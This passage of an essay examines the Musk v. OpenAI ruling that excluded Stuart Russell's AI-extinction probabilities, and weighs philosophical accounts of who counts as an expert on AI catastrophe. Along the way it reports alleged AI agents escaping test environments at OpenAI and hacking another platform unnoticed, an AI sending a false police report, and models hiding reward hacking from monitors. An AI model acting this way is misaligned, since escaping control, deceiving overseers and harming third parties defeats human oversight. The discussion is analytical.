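At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years with no scientific basis, and that such testimony might make jurors fear for their families, Local News Matters reported. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the total would be about 10 to 26 per cent over the decade. The lawyer did not dispute Russell's academic credentials. Musk's lawyers cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that there was a risk, and didn't defend any figure.

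### Why the judge excluded the fourth opinion

Gonzalez Rogers gave her reasons in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026). She found Russell qualified to give opinions on AI's transformative power, its risks and the incentives behind it because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. She rejected the relevance objection because his opinions could help the jury even though he hadn't examined OpenAI's own safety practices. She thought his experience and the evidence of huge private investment were enough for the third opinion.

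Her first reason for excluding the fourth opinion was *hearsay*, which is roughly a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. Russell's report cited other people's probabilities of human extinction, and Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. Experts may rely on other people's findings, as a doctor relies on a blood test, but they may not act as a mere "conduit" for them. If a doctor told a jury that three colleagues thought a man was poisoned, but took no view herself, the other side's lawyers could question her but not the colleagues who held that opinion.

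The second reason was Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets judges exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Gonzalez Rogers thought this was true of the fourth opinion to the extent that it relied on unsupported probabilities.

Neither of the judge's reasons was that Russell lacked expertise, and she did not rule that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction. OpenAI had called the opinion unreliable, but Russell offered no estimate of his own for her to assess. So although she found him qualified to discuss AI's risks, we can't tell from that whether she would have let him give a probability of extinction he had worked out himself.

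Another ruling in the same order suggests that an expert can sometimes present a number without an accepted method behind it. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions. The defendants objected that his method was not an accepted way of valuing anything. Gonzalez Rogers allowed the estimate, partly because Silicon Valley start-ups are unusual and the facts of the case were fairly new. Wazzan had also explained what he based it on, including Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders had considered giving him in 2017. OpenAI could still argue to the jury that he had picked convenient factors.

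Wazzan had at least worked out his range himself, and others could see how. In his report, Russell used probabilities that he had taken from other sources and hadn't analysed, so OpenAI's lawyers had no comparable reasoning to question him about.

### "That is not this trial"

The order left some doubt about whether Russell could mention catastrophe without giving a number, because the judge's reasons were about the probabilities but she had excluded the whole opinion. On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo proposed to show a slide that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. He argued that the order covered only numerical estimates. According to Piedmont Exedra, the judge replied that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, because the trial was about breach of charitable trust.

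"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

This third ground concerned the scope of the case, and it would have excluded even a perfectly reliable forecast. It is compatible with her earlier finding that AI's risks were relevant to Musk's claims. To understand why anyone would want a charity to develop AI, the jury needed to know that the technology has serious risks, but not how bad the worst outcome might be.

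One remark makes it unclear what the judge thought of the risk itself. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that when Molo said the risks were scientifically accepted, the judge answered, "He can testify to the risks I've found credible." She may have meant that she didn't find the risk of extinction credible, or just that Russell had to keep to the opinions she had allowed. The wording may not be exact either, since NTD also quotes her as saying that Musk was "eviscerating" a company where Ortutay has "creating". But the reason she gave for the wider ban was that the trial was not about the risk of extinction.

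### What the jury heard

Russell testified on 4 May. Musk's lawyers had 30 minutes to question him, according to *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026). He told the jury about discrimination by algorithms, chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. When he predicted that AI would take more jobs, OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative, and the judge asked Musk's side to move on. She also struck a comment about Mythos, an Anthropic model, as outside the scope of his testimony.

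He was freer to discuss the race between companies. He said the first to develop artificial general intelligence could end up controlling much of the world's economy, so safety might become a secondary concern. Local News Matters reported that he called making AI systems safe "an unsolved scientific problem". Under cross-examination he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Musk's car company, Tesla, was developing such a system. OpenAI's lawyers also established that he hadn't assessed the company's structure or its safety policies. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) observes that his account of the race did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

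The jury did hear from Musk that AI might kill everyone. He said so earlier in the trial, when explaining why he had wanted an AI laboratory run as a charity. He was describing his own motives, on which he has some authority however little he knows about AI. If Russell, a professor of computer science, had been allowed to say the same thing, the jury would have taken it as evidence about AI.

On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Nobody had asked the jury to judge whether AI is dangerous, so the verdict did not address that question.

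### If catastrophe were the issue

Six months later, four organisations brought a case closer to the one Gonzalez Rogers imagined. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a state court in San Francisco over incidents in which AI systems had acted outside human control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also alleges that an AI system sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

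Disputes over experts usually come much later in a case than this. Rule 702 won't apply then, because California has its own rules of evidence, including a version of the *Frye* test for new scientific techniques. There would also be less reason to worry about frightening jurors, because the plaintiffs are asking for an injunction, which a judge would normally decide without a jury.

If a federal jury instead had to decide whether a company's next AI model posed a danger of catastrophe, testimony about how developers train such models would almost certainly pass Rule 702. Few jurors would already know, for instance, how a model can learn to cheat for high scores, and a researcher could explain this and support the explanation with published experiments.

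Testimony about observed failures would probably pass too, if the witness had run the experiments or studied the data. For example, someone who had analysed the training run with Google's accidental penalty could explain how the researchers counted the hacks the model didn't mention. That witness would have more trouble claiming that the defendant's new model was hiding its cheating. Unless someone had tested that model, a judge might find the gap between the data and the opinion too great, as in the case of the electrician and the mice.

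Testimony about the escape at OpenAI would need similar care. An expert who had examined the company's computer records could explain how the agents got out and why nobody noticed. An expert who had only read about it in a newspaper would just be repeating the newspaper's account, and a court might exclude the testimony for that reason. The California complaint cites newspaper reports for several incidents.

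A probability of extinction would be the hardest part of the testimony to get admitted. The witness could not just quote the survey by Grace and colleagues, because it measures what AI researchers believe, not whether they are right.

The witness might do better by estimating the probability of each step towards a catastrophe and multiplying the results. The multiplication would be uncontroversial, but the result would depend on the witness's opinions, as it did for the optimist and the pessimist in the earlier monitoring example. The estimate would also have no error rate, because there are no past cases to check it against. Wazzan's estimate also relied on judgement, but several of his inputs were financial facts that the other side could check.

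A judge could still admit the number and leave its weak inputs to cross-examination, as Gonzalez Rogers did with Wazzan's, though another judge might exclude it. Rule 403 would also be a weaker objection than in Musk's case, because evidence about extinction is worth more as proof when extinction is the issue, and evidence isn't *unfairly* prejudicial just because it is frightening. But an unsupported number would be worth little in either case.

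A narrower forecast might have a better chance. An expert could testify that the company's monitors would probably miss an escape attempt by a model that can plan without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could test this by telling existing models to try to escape and counting how often the monitors caught the attempt. The jury would learn about one step toward a catastrophe, and the witness wouldn't have to estimate the probability of the other steps.

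Even if the judge admitted an estimate of the probability of extinction, it might not help the side that offered it. If the plaintiffs had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not, an estimate of 26 per cent would help the defence. But a court may instead ask whether the company took reasonable care. A small chance of an enormous loss can then justify an expensive precaution, and the difference between 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent would matter a great deal.

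Rule 702 would also apply to the company's experts. A witness who put the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, as LeCun does, would have no more past cases to rely on than one who put it at 20 per cent. A judge who excluded the higher estimate for lack of past cases should also exclude the lower one. The company's experts could still criticise the plaintiffs' reasoning without giving their own estimate, because the company would not have to prove that its model was safe.

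## Can the accounts be combined, and whom would each count as an expert?

A judge applying Rule 702 considers a witness's evidence, methods and usefulness to the jury together, so the judge doesn't have to choose a single account of expertise. Philosophers could also combine the accounts, but not in either of the two simplest ways. If an expert had to satisfy every account, Wegener would not have been an expert on continental drift, because geologists didn't recognise him, and Shyler would not be an expert on chemistry, because she can't explain it to laypeople. If satisfying any one account were enough, Kobe's reputation would make him an expert translator, although he can't translate.

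### Symptoms and family resemblances

The philosopher Oliver Scholz recommends looking for *symptoms* of expertise instead of trying to define it. Experts typically know more about their domain than other people and understand it better, but none of the symptoms is necessary, just as some people with flu don't have a fever. Shyler can therefore be an expert without being able to teach, provided she has enough of the other symptoms.

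This is a sensible way to use incomplete evidence about a person. But doctors know that fever is a symptom of flu because they can also test for the virus. Without some idea of what expertise is, it is hard to explain why understanding is a symptom of it and fame isn't. The natural answer is that people who understand a subject are more often right about it, but that answer relies on the truth-linked account, which has difficulty with AI catastrophe.

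Majdik and Keith, two scholars of rhetoric, don't think the symptoms all point to a single underlying thing. They think kinds of expertise are related by what Ludwig Wittgenstein called *family resemblance*. He argued that games, including chess, football and patience, have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between relatives. Majdik and Keith think kinds of expertise differ because people need them for different problems.

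They are especially interested in decisions that certified knowledge can inform but not settle. Suppose a family has to decide whether a frail relative should have a risky operation. The surgeon knows how many patients survive it, but a nurse who has looked after this patient for months may be a better judge of what to do.

A minister worried about AI also has several problems and may need a different person for each. But family resemblance is a poor guide to whom the minister should exclude. Astrologers, like astronomers, study for years and calculate the positions of planets. To exclude astrologers, we have to decide that their unreliable predictions matter more than these similarities.

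### A duty to serve

Quast observes that people use "expertise" for a person's competence, for the work that results from it, and for the role of serving clients, and he argues that none of these is more basic than the others. On his definition, the *balanced account*, someone is an expert for a client only if they are able and willing to provide a particular service adequately. They can also lose that status through bad conduct, even if they remain just as competent.

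Quast supports the last part with two examples about wine. In the first, an enthusiast can identify producers and vintages in blind tastings but can't or won't say how. She is still competent, because competence only requires succeeding often enough. In the second, you inherit a wine cellar from your grandfather, who told you that some of the bottles were very valuable. You hire an expert, who offers you far less than you expected. The price is exactly right, but the expert can't or won't explain it. Quast thinks you may then stop regarding this person as an expert, because a service depends on trust as well as reliability.

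If a wine valuer refuses to explain a price, you have less reason to accept it. The valuer still knows as much about wine as before, so it seems better to say that they have lost authority over what you believe, rather than expertise. The same goes for a researcher who announces a probability of AI catastrophe and refuses to give reasons for it.

In Quast's account, the client's needs also determine how good an expert has to be and whom they have to be better than. When his kitchen drain leaked, he told his wife that "our private expert" would fix it, meaning his father-in-law, a keen amateur. The father-in-law had to know more about drains than the couple did, and enough to repair this one. Similarly, a climate scientist needs to know more to brief the United Nations than to talk to a class of schoolchildren.

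Croce objects that expertise is no longer objective if it depends so heavily on who needs what. A plumbing engineer knows far more than the father-in-law, so to call both experts, Quast has to give the father-in-law a tiny domain, such as repairing leaky pipes at the Quasts' home. Croce also thinks the account demands too much, because it excludes experts who, like Shyler, can't explain their work to the public. He adds that if clients' standards help determine who is an expert, clients who know little are more likely to trust the wrong people.

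The debate continued in 2019 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal. Markus Seidel criticized the normative side of the account in *Balancing the Normativity of Expertise*. Quast also answered Croce, who in his view had accused him of inconsistency, of counting the wrong people as experts, and of giving a definition unsuited to its subject.

Quast (2020) argues in *On How Expertise Ascriptions Work* that whether it is true to call someone an expert depends on the speaker's context and on the standards of whoever assesses the claim. This helps answer the charge of inconsistency, because a fact can be relative without being a matter of opinion. For example, whether a town is to the north depends on where you are, not on what you think. The account is less helpful to a minister, who still needs to know which standards are appropriate for advice about AI catastrophe.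 Fuller objects instead that Quast tried to do justice to so many earlier views that his account became confused. Fuller would keep the expert's role clearly separate from competence.

A minister can already apply part of the balanced account by checking whether an adviser answers questions about a forecast and explains how they reached it. It is harder to tell whether the adviser's service is adequate, unless that service is only to explain the dispute.

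### More evidence and better reasoning

Thomas Grundmann begins with some commonplace claims about experts and asks which definition fits them all. For example, experts are more competent than laypeople, and nobody becomes an expert just by being told a lot of truths. The second claim is a problem for any definition based on true beliefs, because Max gets many true beliefs from his mathematician friend without becoming an expert.

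Requiring knowledge instead of true belief doesn't exclude Max, since he presumably comes to know a theorem when a reliable mathematician tells him it is true. Requiring understanding does exclude him. But Grundmann thinks it also excludes Ramanujan, who had no proofs of his results but was obviously an expert. He therefore proposes an *evidence-linked account*, on which someone is an expert in a domain at a given time if and only if they meet three conditions:

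- Evidence: they have more evidence about the domain than most people at that time.
- Reasoning: they are better than most people at reasoning from that evidence.
- Competence: as a result, they are sufficiently competent in the domain, meaning that they can form many beliefs about it reliably.

Max fails the reasoning condition because he can't do any advanced mathematics himself. Ramanujan is supposed to meet all three conditions, but it isn't obvious what his evidence was if he had no proofs. He had studied a book that listed thousands of results, mostly with little or no proof, and he calculated many examples himself. If that was his evidence, he had plenty. But someone who can see from thousands of results what the next one should be seems to understand something about how they fit together. Croce could therefore say that Ramanujan understood mathematics, and that Grundmann is wrong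 to think this requires being able to give proofs.

We can apply the evidence condition to AI catastrophe without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen. Other specialists can ask a candidate which experiments and arguments the candidate knows, and what each one showed.

The reasoning condition involves truth, since Grundmann explains better reasoning as more *conditionally reliable*, which roughly means that it more often leads to true conclusions when it starts from true information. But examiners can test this on questions they can already answer. For example, they could describe how a company trained a model, leave out what happened, and ask the candidate to predict whether the model would hide its cheating. A good score wouldn't prove that the candidate reasons equally well about catastrophe, but it would be some evidence of skill.

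The competence condition is different, because someone can have the best evidence available and reason from it better than anyone else but still usually be wrong. Suppose a seismologist who predicts the decade of the next great earthquake on a fault is right one time in ten, while most people who guess are right one time in 50. She is five times as accurate, but not competent enough for anyone to rely on her answer. To find out whether AI catastrophe is like this, we would need to know how often the best-informed people are right about it.

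Grundmann agrees that competence is the hardest part for laypeople to judge. He thinks they can usually assume that a working scientist meets the other two conditions. He gives little weight to success in teaching, because people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. He advises laypeople to trust science to select people who are at least minimally competent, and then to side with the consensus among them. He thinks they should withdraw this trust if they learn that scientists have tolerated fraud or suppressed dissent, as Soviet biologists did under Trofim Lysenko.

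This is reasonable advice about climate change, but there is no consensus to side with on AI catastrophe. Even scientists as distinguished as Bengio and LeCun disagree about it.

### Could a group be the expert?

The evidence about AI catastrophe may be too varied for one person to master, since it covers how AI models learn, how companies compete and how armies make decisions. Perhaps a group could be an expert on AI catastrophe even if none of its members is.

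In *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Croce defines a *collective expert* as a group that has more true beliefs about a domain than most people and groups do, and has research virtues such as curiosity and open-mindedness. He elsewhere requires experts to have superior understanding, but he sets this aside here because it is complicated to say what group understanding is.

In one of Croce's examples, a team of engineers tests a new material for drones. Each engineer does one part of the test and enters the results into a computer, which combines them and reliably predicts that the material will be resilient enough. Croce holds that the team then knows this, even though no individual engineer does. A group can also have virtues that its members lack. A team of biologists may be open-minded because it reconsiders its theories when the evidence turns against them, even if some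 of its members are stubborn at home.

Max and his mathematician friend are also very good at mathematics as a pair, but only because the friend is. The engineers are a better example of a collective expert because each contributes something the others lack.

Uygun Tunç reaches a similar conclusion by treating scientific experts as reliable informants. A large experiment in particle physics may need so many kinds of specialist that no individual can assess all the evidence. On this view, the whole collaboration is the expert, and it informs others through a spokesperson or a joint paper. Its methods of producing evidence and checking for errors must be reliable. The main contributors must also understand how the evidence supports the conclusion and know whether the checks have undermined it.

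Rivals can form such a group if they agree on a test. Uygun Tunç describes two camps of psychologists with different theories of stereotypes. One camp thought people spontaneously judge social groups by warmth and competence. The other thought people judge them by social and economic success and by how progressive or conservative the groups' beliefs are, and denied that warmth mattered. A study that the two camps designed together showed that people use warmth, success and beliefs. Each camp had overlooked something, so a reader would have learned more from both camps together than from either alone.

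The eight-week project on AI risk also brought rivals together, but they still disagreed widely at the end, so a spokesperson would have had no joint answer to report. Even if they had agreed, they could all have been wrong. To know that a group was a reliable informant on AI catastrophe, we would need a way to test its methods on that question. But a well-chosen group could have more of the evidence, and check its reasoning more thoroughly, than any member could alone.

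### Five candidates

Suppose a minister is considering five people as experts on AI catastrophe:

- An AI researcher has helped build several leading models and often advises governments about AI, but has never worked on safety or read much about catastrophe.
- An alignment researcher has shown that a popular method of monitoring AI models fails. She knows the arguments on both sides and explains them well, but few people have heard of her and nobody has asked for her advice.
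- A forecaster has one of the best records on questions about the next year or two. After studying AI risk for several weeks, the forecaster has published an estimate with reasons, which some investors use.
- A journalist explains both sides accurately to a large audience. When a new argument appears, the journalist phones researchers to find out whether it is any good.
- A physicist with a Nobel Prize signs warnings about AI after reading one popular book about it.

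The table is based on the assumptions that helping laypeople means helping them understand the subject, since nobody can yet tell which answers are true, and that finding an error in other people's work counts as progress.

| Account | AI researcher | Alignment researcher | Forecaster | Journalist | Physicist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Yes: governments ask for advice | No: too few people know of her | Yes, for the investors | No: the audience sees a reporter | Yes: the public listens to the warnings |
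| Truth-linked | Unknown: knows AI, but nobody can check beliefs about catastrophe | Unknown: nobody can check her main beliefs | Unknown: the record covers other questions | Only in Goldman's weak sense: knows the debate, but can't answer new questions | No: a correct warning would be just one true belief |
| Novice-oriented | No: can explain AI, but not the arguments about catastrophe | Yes: can explain the arguments | Doubtful: can explain one estimate, but perhaps not the wider debate | Yes: explains both sides | No: knows little more than the readers |
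| Research-oriented | No: doesn't know this field's open questions | Yes: found an error that others can check | Not shown: has offered an estimate, but no new argument or method | No: depends on others for new ideas | No: has nothing new to contribute |
| Balanced | No: has the role, but not the competence | Not yet: has the competence, but no clients | Unknown: nobody can tell whether the forecast is adequate | Yes, as a guide to the debate | No: has the role, but not the competence |
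| Evidence-linked | Doubtful: has relevant evidence, but little practice in reasoning about catastrophe | Unknown: meets the evidence and reasoning conditions, but nobody can check her competence | Unknown, for the same reason | No: leaves the reasoning to others | No: has shown no skill in reasoning about AI |

The AI researcher and the physicist clearly count as experts only on the social account. The physicist would remain famous without learning more about AI, but the researcher could do better on the other accounts by spending a year studying the arguments about catastrophe. The domain also matters. If the minister wanted to know how companies train language models, the AI researcher would count as an expert on almost every account.

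Whether the alignment researcher counts as an expert also depends on the domain. She counts as one on the research-oriented account because monitoring is part of the subject of AI catastrophe. If the domain were only the question of whether a catastrophe will happen, her discovery might not count as progress, since it rules out neither answer.

Scholz's approach has no row because symptoms come in degrees, but the alignment researcher probably has the most of them. Majdik and Keith could say that each person except the physicist is an expert on a different problem. The AI researcher knows how the models work, and the alignment researcher knows how monitoring can fail. The forecaster is good at turning mixed evidence into a probability, and the journalist knows what each side thinks. The physicist can get people to pay attention, but doing that requires fame rather than knowledge of the subject.

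The minister could appoint these four to a committee. The AI researcher could correct the forecaster's mistakes about how companies train models, and the alignment researcher could point out arguments the others had missed. Together they would meet the evidence and reasoning conditions better than any of them does alone. But suppose after a year the forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the alignment researcher put it at 30. The average, 15.5 per cent, would be at least as close to the right figure as the worse of the two estimates, but nobody could show that it was close.
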